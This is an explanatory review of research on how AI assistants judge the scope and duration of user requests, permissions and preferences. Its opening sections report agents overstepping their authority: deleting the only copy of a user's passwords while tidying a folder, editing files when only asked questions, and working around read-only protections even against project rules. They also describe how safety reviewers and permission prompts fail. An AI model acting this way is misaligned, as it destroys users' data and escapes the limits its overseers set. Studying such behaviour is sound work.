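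The reviewer itself can over-generalise an approval. An early version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, the user might have approved a similar action earlier, but Anthropic says a single approval doesn't establish a pattern.

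### How often agents exceed their authority

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents ordinary tasks that they could complete without exceeding the user's authority. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

The software around a model strongly affected how often it exceeded its authority. Over 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent that tends to stop and ask before continuing. The researchers had turned off the permission prompts, so the higher figure doesn't describe Claude Code as people normally use it.

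The models overstepped less often when the request stated its scope. In 76 scenarios, the researchers compared requests with and without a paragraph that set out what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.6 overstepped from 3.9% to 15.8%. For GLM-4.6, the share rose from 0% to 17.1%. But the researchers had picked these scenarios by hand. In the larger set, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the effect on GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

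In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three newer models on 100 real coding sessions, with another model taking over as the user partway through. In one version, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of these changes affected only comments or documents, so the figures for working code would be lower.

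In another version, the agent needed to change a read-only file. The models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they treated it as a fault. When the project's instructions prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions, so the effectiveness of a standing rule can vary by model. Serious overreach was uncommon even in sessions designed to invite it, and about seven in ten of those sessions received the lowest possible score.

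Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which examined 20,574 real sessions for places where developers objected to what an agent had done. Such problems became less common overall, but violations of developers' constraints made up a growing share of them. The violations themselves may not have become more frequent, because the total was shrinking.

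### What a human agent may assume

Lawyers have long dealt with a similar question about agents, who act on the instructions of another person, the principal. Older American law distinguished a special agent, authorised for a single transaction, from a general agent, authorised for a continuing series of them. Someone hired to sell one house was a special agent, and the manager of a shop was a general agent. This resembles the difference between a one-off instruction and a standing preference, but it doesn't help when the principal hasn't made clear which kind of agent they want.

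The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, relies more on the agent's judgement. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, an agent may do what the principal has asked for or implied, and may take steps necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the agent should interpret the principal as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context. Past dealings are part of that context, so an agent whose principal has approved the same purchase every month for a year has better grounds to make it again than one who has received a single approval.

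A driver who has to deliver a package across the country may buy petrol without asking. But in a 2018 case that the casebook describes, a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in the client's hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so. An assistant can likewise take the obvious steps in a task without checking each one, but trust in one area doesn't extend to another. In tool-drift, models wrongly act as if it does.

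Section 2.01, quoted in Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, requires the agent to reasonably believe, at the time of acting, that the principal wants the action. An assistant that followed this rule would avoid the temporary overwriting that Zhao and colleagues studied, because its permission to skip confirmations in a sandbox would end when it left the sandbox.

The analogy has limits. A human agent usually remembers the conversation in which the principal gave an instruction, whereas an assistant may have only a note that leaves out the reason. Saved permission rules don't involve reasonable interpretation, since the software just compares a command with the rule's text. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it, in which the agent has a duty of loyalty. A language model isn't a legal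 person, and the user can't sue it for breaking that duty. The law often deals with unauthorised acts afterwards, for example by refusing to enforce a contract against the principal, but a court can't restore a deleted database that had no backup.

### Narrow permissions and careless approval

An assistant has good reason to read permissions more narrowly than preferences. Under the threshold described earlier, it would have to be almost certain that permission to delete files was meant to last before treating it that way. Permissions also remove safeguards, whereas an instruction such as "show me every draft" adds one, and applying that instruction too widely only means the user has to look at a few unnecessary drafts. When an assistant can't tell how long the user meant a restriction or permission to apply, it therefore makes sense to keep following the restriction but stop relying on the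 permission.

An assistant can apply a preference more broadly as long as the preference affects things the user will see. One reason not to extend this to hidden settings is that a preference for speed can act there as permission to skip safety checks.

The main objection to narrow permissions is that they produce constant prompts, which people learn to approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off, and that 62% of users had either worked with prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a command. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably safe, and users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

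An experiment with 1,053 paid testers examined this more directly. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition seems to have made people less careful, but most testers missed the danger even early on. They were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have taken less care than they would at work.

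Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because agents that interrupt people less can do more work. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

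This evidence is a stronger argument against asking people about every action than against reading permissions narrowly. An automatic reviewer can hold an agent to a narrow permission without interrupting anyone. In an earlier test on 10,000 of Anthropic's tool calls, one wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. Users can also reduce prompts by saving precise rules. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends allowing a specific command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and warns against allowing everything that begins with "python", which would let the agent run almost any program.

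## Why do users have to repeat lasting requests?

Reading requests narrowly is safer when an agent can do damage, but it can also leave users repeating themselves. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases one complaint to a coding agent as "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." *SWE-chat* (2026) sorted real coding sessions by how the user behaved and found that the most common type of user keeps correcting the agent's output while pursuing the same goal, though not every correction is a repeat.

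An agent may repeat a mistake because it never stored the user's complaint. Or it may have stored a rule against leaving debug files behind but not applied it to a test database it created, although the user would object to both for the same reason. It may also have had the right rule in its context window and left the files behind anyway. Saving more notes would help only in the first case.

### Requests that the assistant never stored

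Some set-ups miss most lasting preferences, as Qwen3.5-9B did when it had to record them with a software tool. A model with detailed instructions can do much better. TellOnce turns a user's corrections into rules for a coding agent. To test which instructions it keeps, Zhou and colleagues took 24 recurring behaviours from real correction logs and worded an instruction about each in eight ways. Some versions were meant to last, some applied only to the current task, and some left it unclear when the rule should take effect.

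Using Gemma 4 31B, an open model, the system stored 113 of the 120 lasting instructions and none of the 48 local or 24 unclear ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate overall and held back only 18 of the unclear ones. The researchers worded each instruction to settle the right answer, so the test doesn't show what the system would do with a bare "keep it short".

An assistant may also store a request as a rule but fail to retrieve it when it applies. TellOnce selects the rules that seem relevant to each task, which gets harder as the number of rules grows. With 47 rules stored, it selected 93% of the ones that applied. With 497, it selected 80%, and about three in ten of its selections didn't apply. Someone who has used an assistant for years may have to repeat a request because the assistant has stored so many others.

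### Preferences that don't reach a new case

Users can't list every situation in which they want something. *Towards Natural Personalization* tests whether models can infer what users leave unsaid. Each of its 100 invented users has ten preferences that emerge in conversation and three more that never come up but follow from similar reasons. For example, someone who cooks at home for their health, hikes instead of going to the gym and buys only cruelty-free cosmetics might also want natural cleaning products.

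The models saw conversations in which the original preferences emerged gradually from the user's experiences. They then answered open questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers for awareness of the preference, fit with it and general usefulness. The models scored lower on the new cases than on the original preferences.

In a second version, a sentence before the question told the model to recall the user's preferences and match its answer to them. This reminder helped every model. Five of the seven, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, then did better on the new cases than they had on the original preferences without the reminder. Those models could evidently make the inference but didn't make it unprompted. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but still scored lower than they had on the original preferences without the reminder, so the extra step of inference was probably difficult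 in itself for them.

It is less clear that a model should always extend a preference to a new area. The researchers' own rules allow this only if the same reason applies and the new area of life is close to the original one. If a user wants bullet points in work emails, the assistant may reasonably structure a meeting summary as an outline, but it shouldn't conclude that the user is impatient and become blunt in casual chat. Some of the test's examples go further than that. One invented user likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional make-up, and the model is expected to infer that she dislikes formulaic blockbuster films. Plenty of people with those tastes enjoy blockbusters. The researchers checked that each new preference could reasonably follow from the old ones, but because the users were invented, nobody could confirm that it was true. A model that failed to extend such a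 preference may only have been cautious.

### Preferences that the model has in view and ignores

A model can ignore a preference even in the conversation where the user stated it. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, give the example of a user who says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Their test, PrefEval, places unrelated chat between the preference and the question. Nothing has to go into memory, because the user's statement usually remains in the context window. Even so, most of the models they tested followed fewer than 10% of the preferences after ten exchanges. The table gives results for questions about restaurants, with and without a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences:

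| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten exchanges, Gemini could find the preference but hardly ever used it unprompted. After 300 exchanges, the reminder helped only o1-preview. These models date from 2024, and the low scores also reflect the questions, which the researchers chose so that an ordinary answer would break the preference. A model that ignored preferences completely would therefore score close to zero. In everyday use, many ordinary answers suit the user anyway.

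The reminders introduced other mistakes. Some answers acknowledged the preference and then recommended something that violated it, while others invented preferences for the user. Stating more preferences made Claude 3 Sonnet more likely to follow the first one. In a separate test, models also followed a preference more often when it conflicted with something the user had said earlier, perhaps because several preferences draw more of a model's attention to what the user wants.

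Zhou and colleagues looked for the same problem in coding agents. They collected 32 long transcripts of one person's work over about two months and found 142 cases where an agent's behaviour violated a correction. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files. The task descriptions didn't mention the preferences. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help:

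| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No information about the preferences | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0, a widely used memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with their scope and a test for each, checked during the work | 70.1% |

An agent can have access to a preference and still not comply with it, which the researchers call the access–compliance gap. When agents could see all the rules, compliance rose by 23 percentage points, but they still failed almost half the checks. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. Choosing the relevant rules for them made no real difference.

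The improvement to 70.1% was the combined effect of stating the rules more precisely and testing the agent's work against them. Agents probably ignore an average preference less often than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose complaints that this user had made repeatedly.

#### How TellOnce turns a correction into a check

TellOnce leaves the underlying model unchanged and works alongside the agent in six steps:

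1. It examines the user's message for a possible correction, and prefers a false alarm to a miss.
2. It decides whether the request should last. It reads the recent conversation to find out what the user is referring to, but any rule has to rest on the user's own words. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" ends with the task, whereas "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule the first time the user says it.
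3. It extracts the behaviour the user wants, its scope, and any conditions and exceptions. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, it doesn't create an active rule.
4. It compares the result with existing rules and may reuse, revise or replace one. If a user normally wants concise answers, "be detailed this time" leaves that rule alone, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. The system removes a requirement only when the user explicitly takes it back.
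5. It tries to write a check for the rule, which specifies when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation.
6. In later tasks, it shows the agent the relevant rules and tells it that the user's current instructions take precedence. It then runs the checks, and can block an action or ask the agent to revise its work up to three times.

Suppose the user says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." The agent later edits a file with a comment that the program retries once because an old server drops idle connections. The agent passes if it rewords the comment, but fails if it keeps the retry and deletes the reason. When the system has no record of the original comment, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as a pass.

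Ordinary code can check a word limit, but TellOnce uses code only for rules that apply everywhere. "Keep emails to my manager under 100 words" applies only to some emails, so a language model has to judge whether each email is covered. Many other rules can't be checked. In a test with 31 rules, the system correctly recognised that it couldn't judge 19 of them from the evidence available while the agent worked. It produced fully working checks for 8 of the other 12. A clear rule without a check remains as guidance, which the agent might ignore.

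#### Results on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues next tested the whole process, from correction to later behaviour. They used ClawArena, where files change while the agent works, and the travel-planning tasks in MemoryArena. Simulated users corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze each system's memory and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table gives the share of answers that violated at least one preference. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems:

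| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules without checks | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
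| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

For travel planning, clearly written rules accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On ClawArena, the checks reduced violations by a further 15 or 16 percentage points, though Haiku still violated a preference in more than two thirds of its answers. The agents performed the tasks about as well as with other memory systems.

The evidence comes from only three invented users. When tested against the histories of five real people, the simulation method predicted well when someone would correct an agent, but it identified the preference behind the correction only about two thirds of the time. One model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the simulated corrections, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final answers. If it misread a preference the same way each time, TellOnce would score well for satisfying the misreading.

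These results also don't show how well TellOnce separates lasting requests from local ones. During learning, the researchers gave each memory system only the sentences that expressed reusable preferences, so they had already done most of the sorting. The violation rate counts only preferences that an agent failed to follow, so it misses rules the agent applied where they didn't belong.

### When an old request should lapse

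An agent that follows its rules reliably can still annoy a user who no longer wants them. Suppose the assistant has the rule "keep emails to my manager under 100 words". Later events should affect it differently:

| What happens | What should happen to the rule |
|---|---|
| The user says "make this one longer" | It stays, but doesn't apply to this email |
| The user says "200 words is fine from now on" | The new limit replaces the old one |
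| The user says "stop worrying about length" | It ends, and no other limit replaces it |
| The user mentions starting a new job | It has nothing to apply to, and shouldn't pass to the new manager |

A system that deletes old entries can't later distinguish a preference the user changed from one the user only withdrew. This is one reason Lu and colleagues gave HabitusMem's records a status field.

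Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, measured how well assistants let go of old information. They simulated conversations with ten people over a week, a month and a quarter of a year, during which the users added, changed and withdrew preferences and other details. Each question has a list of current information that the answer should include and, where relevant, outdated information that it should leave out. If P is the share of the current information included and F is the share of the outdated information left out, then:

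score = max(0, P − λ · (1 − F))

The weight λ is the fraction of all items on the two lists that are outdated. Suppose a user has tired of Christopher Nolan's films and now prefers Wes Anderson's, and an assistant recommends one of each. P is 1 because the assistant included the one current preference, and F is 0 because it failed to leave out the one outdated preference. One of the two items is outdated, so λ is 0.5. The score is 0.5, whereas a test that checked only for the current preference would give a score of 1.

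The memory systems scored lower on recommendations over longer periods. MemoBase, the best of the six over a week, scored 69 out of 100 for that period but 46 over a quarter. Outdated information also lowered the memory systems' scores more over longer periods. It lowered scores less for models that read the conversations directly, but only because the older conversations no longer fitted in their context windows, so the models lost current information too.

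Uddin and colleagues examined 25 bad recommendations from the best memory system and attributed 16 to outdated preferences. For example, the assistant suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, so their scores are a poor guide to current products.

#### Changes that the user doesn't announce

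People don't always tell an assistant that an old preference has ended. In an example from Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning the next week's commute shouldn't suggest the bike, though nobody has told it to forget about cycling. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 cases in which a later remark made an earlier one out of date, and asked about each in three ways. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models and memory systems they tested:

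| Type of question | Example | The remark concerns the same fact | The remark has a knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old information still holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Makes a practical request | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |
| Assumes that the old information holds | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |

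The gap between the first two rows resembles the one in TellOnce, because the model often recognised that something had changed but didn't act on it. The last row is harder to interpret. If a user says they cycle every day, that is newer evidence than the broken leg, and an assistant could reasonably believe them.

Memory systems often kept both old and new information without choosing between them. LightMem, the strongest existing system, found the newer information for 68% of practical requests, but still gave a bad answer in 79% of those cases. Chao and colleagues' system, CUPMem, checks whether each old entry still holds when new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 9% to 68%, but scored only 32% and 43% on practical requests.

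A cyclist with a broken leg may recover, so an assistant should suspend the cyclist's preference instead of deleting it.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested changes that are harder to infer. In one case, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. The best accuracy among 25 models was 52.8%, where guessing would give 20%. The models chose the user's old preference in 29% of their wrong answers, slightly more than the 25% that random mistakes would produce. They were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their difficulty had some other cause.

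Models do considerably better when the user says that a preference has changed. When Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations and added one sentence from the user stating the change, accuracy rose from 27% to 49% for GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 69% for Gemini 4 Argon.

An assistant could drop saved preferences after any major event in a user's life to avoid following outdated ones, but this would probably make repetition worse. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. The participants described experiences they had planned and rated six preferences that each one might affect, before and after it happened. Only 17.5% of the events shifted several of those preferences substantially. The figure may be higher for major changes such as a new job, since planned experiences are usually smaller. But if most events leave most preferences unchanged,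 the assistant would often discard preferences the user still held, and the user would have to state them again.

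## When should an assistant ask how far a request reaches?

An assistant that drops old preferences makes users repeat themselves, while one that keeps every preference will apply some where they no longer fit. An assistant could avoid both mistakes by asking, for example, "Should I keep emails to your manager this short from now on?" But the user has to stop, think about emails they haven't written yet and reply.

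Whether the question is worth that effort depends on what the assistant would do without an answer. In the earlier example, one request for a shorter email raised the probability of a lasting wish to 0.6. If both kinds of mistake cost 1, generalising has an expected loss of 0.4 and treating the request as local has an expected loss of 0.6. An assistant that couldn't ask would generalise, so a question that settles the matter is worth asking if it costs the user less than 0.4. With c as the cost of the question, the assistant should ask when:

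c < min[(1 − p) · C_over, p · C_under]

If the loss from generalising wrongly is 50, as it might be with permission to delete files, the expected loss is 20 from generalising and 0.6 from treating the permission as local. Asking is worth at most 0.6, because an assistant without an answer would treat the permission as local, and at worst the user would have to grant it again. The risk of a dangerous mistake therefore adds less to the case for asking than we might expect, as long as the assistant has a safe alternative.

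The number of future tasks can matter more. The user answers the question once, but a wrong guess can do damage in every later task it affects. If the request affects ten more emails and nothing corrects the assistant in between, the limit in the first example rises from 0.4 to 4. In practice, a user who receives an unwanted short email will probably object, which stops the damage early. The case for asking is therefore strongest when the assistant will do many similar tasks that the user won't check. If the user was filling in a form they will never see again, the question isn't worth asking.

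These figures hold only if users know the answer. If they answer correctly only 90% of the time, the value of the question in the first example falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

The wording of the question matters too. Suppose the assistant gives "this email only" a probability of 0.4, "emails to this manager" 0.35 and "all emails" 0.25, and any wrong choice counts as a loss of 1. Guessing "this email only" gives an expected loss of 0.6. Asking "Do you want all your emails this short?" reduces it to 0.35, because a "no" leaves two possibilities open. Asking about emails to the manager reduces it to 0.25. Offering all three options reduces it to zero, provided the user can choose between them.

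### Two thresholds and the cost of interrupting

Eric Horvitz described an early application of this reasoning to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program, LookOut, read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

LookOut chose whichever option had the highest expected utility. Offering an unwanted appointment is usually less annoying than creating one, but asking about a wanted appointment is slower than simply creating it. Asking is therefore best at middling probabilities, between one threshold for speaking up and a higher one for acting. The same method gives thresholds for scope. In this table, failing to generalise always costs 1:

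| Cost of generalising wrongly | Cost of a question | Treat as local if p is | Ask if p is | Generalise if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Above 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | Below 0.5 | Never | Above 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.2 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.996 | Above 0.996 |

How disruptive a question is also depends on when the assistant asks it. Horvitz treated an unwanted interruption as more disruptive the more deeply the user was concentrating on something else. He recorded how long people read a message before opening their calendar, found that they took longer over longer messages, and made LookOut wait longer after those messages before offering help. If the user ignored a question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could set the two thresholds themselves.

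An assistant has more freedom over when to ask about scope, because it doesn't need the answer to finish the current email. It can ask after the user accepts the draft, or wait until the user next writes to the manager. Waiting avoids questions about emails the user never writes, but it only works if the user is available to answer when the assistant needs to know.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model do these calculations. The model estimates how likely each possible intention is, simulates the answers to several questions, and asks the best one only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for asking. The tests included guessing an animal, where a correct answer was worth 1, and diagnosing an illness, where it was worth 10. A rule such as "ask until 90% sure" applies the same threshold to both. The new method matched or beat the best hand-tuned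 alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. But the researchers fixed the value of each outcome in advance, whereas an assistant has to guess how much an unwanted short email would bother someone.

### When a correction is cheaper than a question

An assistant can also learn how far a request reaches by acting and letting the user object. Suppose that answering a question and correcting a draft each count as a loss of 0.2 for the user. If the assistant generalises when p is 0.6, the user has to correct it only four times in ten, so the average loss is 0.08, compared with 0.2 for asking. But this assumes that the user notices every mistake. If they miss half of them, and each missed mistake counts as a loss of 1, the average rises to 0.24, and asking is better.

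Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into a system called REVOIR. They tested it on ambiguous questions, both with and without letting a simulated user correct the answer. With a small Llama model, allowing corrections lowered the total number of questions and corrections for REVOIR but raised it for every other method.

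In a second test, an assistant had to cook meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, about six percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Giving ordinary models more time to reason didn't help much, and in the test with ambiguous questions it generally made them ask less.

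A user's correction may not change the saved note that caused the mistake. If the user says "make this one longer", the assistant may lengthen the draft but keep its note about short emails. Relying on corrections to fix a misjudged scope works only if the assistant also reconsiders the note.

### Knowing what to ask

An assistant can only calculate the value of questions it has thought of. ATRBench, Wu and colleagues' test of 284 standing rules, measures whether agents think of useful questions. Each of its 20 simulated users has about 14 hidden rules, such as avoiding crowded events, and never volunteers them. The agent first handles about 28 everyday tasks for the user and can ask about preferences along the way. The user gives a prepared answer if a question matches a rule and otherwise expresses no strong preference.

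The agent then has to complete one new task for each rule while the user is offline. It passes only if its first relevant action follows the rule, because nobody is there to correct it. The researchers compared agents that had no guidance, agents encouraged to ask when it seemed worthwhile, agents told to ask one question in every earlier session, and agents given the relevant rule:

| Model | Passed with no guidance | Passed when encouraged to ask | Passed when told to ask every time | Passed when given the rule | Compulsory questions that matched a rule |
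|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 91.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3% | 19.4% | 25.3% | 93.0% | 8.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 82.5% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0% | 21.2% | 23.9% | 89.5% | 8.6% |
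| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7% | 23.2% | 26.5% | 93.0% | 10.4% |

The agents passed 15.0% to 23.7% of the tasks without guidance and 82.5% to 96.7% when they had the rule. Neither prompt closed more than 15.5% of that gap. Encouragement had little effect on most models, and six of the eight still asked in at most about one session in seven.

Every model except MiniMax M2.7 followed the instruction to ask every time, but only 6.0% to 10.4% of these seven models' questions matched a hidden rule. They learned only one or two of a user's 14 rules from about 28 questions. They then applied 70% to 87% of the learned rules that the researchers checked, so the main obstacle was choosing the right question.

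The current task gives few clues about which preference to ask about. Someone booking a restaurant may have firm views about noise, deposits, distance or none of these, and the request doesn't show which. For 72% of the rules, at least one earlier task involved the same kind of action, so the agents often had a natural opportunity to ask, but they still had to pick one preference out of many possible ones.

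The questions' low success rate is partly due to the test. A real person asked about deposits might well have a useful answer, but a simulated user has one only if the researchers wrote a rule about it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the results reflect which preferences a model expects people to have. The gap between knowing and not knowing the rule is more robust, staying at or above 62.7 percentage points in all three reruns with each of two models.

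Questions about scope should be easier to choose, because the user has already raised the subject. After a request for a shorter email, the assistant knows that length matters and only has to find out where else it matters. ATRBench doesn't test this, because its users never mention the preference beforehand. Its results are better evidence about assistants that search for unstated preferences than about assistants that follow up on a request.

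### Alternatives to a direct question

A direct question is the most explicit way to involve the user, but an assistant has several others. They differ most in what happens if the user doesn't respond:

| Approach | What the assistant might write | If the user doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Should I keep emails to your manager under 100 words?" | The scope remains unclear |
| Stated assumption | "I've kept this under 100 words, like the last one." | The assistant may keep relying on the assumption |
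| Offer to save | "I can remember this for emails to your manager." | The request stays local |
| Notice with undo | "Saved: emails to your manager under 100 words. Undo?" | The request becomes a standing preference |
| Waiting for a second request | Nothing | The request stays local |

A notice with an undo button suits preferences that do little harm if the assistant applies them too widely, such as email length. An offer is safer for permissions, because a user who ignores it hasn't agreed to anything. Waiting for a second request makes the user repeat the request once, and in the earlier calculation the second request raised the probability of a lasting wish to 0.9. But some users will shorten the next email themselves, so the assistant will never see a second request.

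User studies so far cover only parts of this comparison. None seems to have tested notices with an undo option, or waiting for a second request, against the other approaches.

In Cahyono's experiments on stored preferences for short answers, with a one-line instruction, only 2% to 8% of answers had a gap that the model didn't mention, but most of the missing information was still missing. This suggests that stating an assumption gives users a chance to object without making the answer any better. In four of the five models, listing the essential points before applying the user's profile restored more of the content.

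#### Asking for approval before saving

The largest relevant user study is in *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their system proposes memories to programmers, each with a suggested scope (the session, the project or everything the person does), and saves only those they approve. It also shows which memories the coding agent is using and later checks whether the agent followed them. The researchers divided 132 people into three equal groups to build two web applications. One group used this system, one used automatic saving and one used a shared text file.

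| | Proposals for approval | Automatic saving | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between stored content and what the person wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Score for the finished applications | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Average number of times people checked memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Average number of times people approved or changed something | 25.3 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

People who used the approval system did far more checking and approving, yet they didn't report a higher workload or take detectably longer. This is encouraging for offers to save a preference, although the study can't separate the effect of approval from the effects of the system's other features.

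The results for scope were weaker. In the approval group, the stored scope matched what people wanted for 75.7% of memories, so people had approved about a quarter of them with the wrong scope. The 75.7% was better than the shared file's 57.8%, but not significantly better than automatic saving. The two applications were similar, so a rule from one would often suit the other, which may have hidden some of the benefit of approval. Some people may also have approved the text of a memory without thinking about its scope, much as users of coding agents approve commands without reading them closely.

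People may want fewer requests for approval once they have used a system that makes them. In interviews before Zhang and colleagues built their system, all 12 programmers wanted the agent to ask before saving anything. Nine programmers then used the finished system on their own work for a week, and some of them wanted fewer confirmations. One had stated how they preferred to name variables and thought the system should have saved this directly as a personal preference. Asking about scope is of little use when the user has already said that a preference is general.

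People who use AI for company also differ in whether they want to be asked for approval. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight of them about their companions' memory. One wanted the companion to ask each time before using a memory, while others cared more about being able to inspect, correct and delete what it had kept. Nobody objected to being asked, but eight interviews can't show how common any of these views is. Asking permission can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, because asking whether the companion may mention a painful episode can remind someone of what they want to forget.

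At present, assistants store most memories without asking the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that 4.64% followed a direct command from the user, close to the 4% that Dash and colleagues found in their smaller collection. An assistant that waited for commands would therefore store very little. But the 2,050 memories that Dash and colleagues studied came from 1,058 conversations, so asking for approval of each one would have interrupted each conversation about twice on average. An assistant could interrupt less by discarding memories that are unlikely to matter later and asking about the rest together at the end of the conversation.

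### Burden and personal information

Assistants that ask more questions may wear users out and collect more information about them than they need. Wu and colleagues warn that a system trained to acquire preferences could "over-elicit personal information", ask intrusive questions or keep the answers for longer than users expect. They recommend that users be able to store, update and delete what an assistant learns. ATRBench's main score doesn't deduct anything for questions, so training a model to maximise it would reward the model for asking as much as possible.

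The objection is weaker against questions about scope. "Should I do this for all emails to your manager?" concerns something the user has just brought up, and the answer reveals little else. A question like "Do you avoid crowds?" could lead someone to disclose an anxiety disorder to an assistant they only asked to book a table. Asking for the user's reason falls in between. A reason often settles the scope better than a yes or no, but it may involve the user's health or their manager's.

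Inferring a preference instead of asking doesn't protect privacy either, because the assistant still holds information about the user, who may not know it is there. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cautions that a prediction of what users would like isn't consent to collect or keep information about them. An assistant can also protect privacy by treating the request as local and storing nothing.

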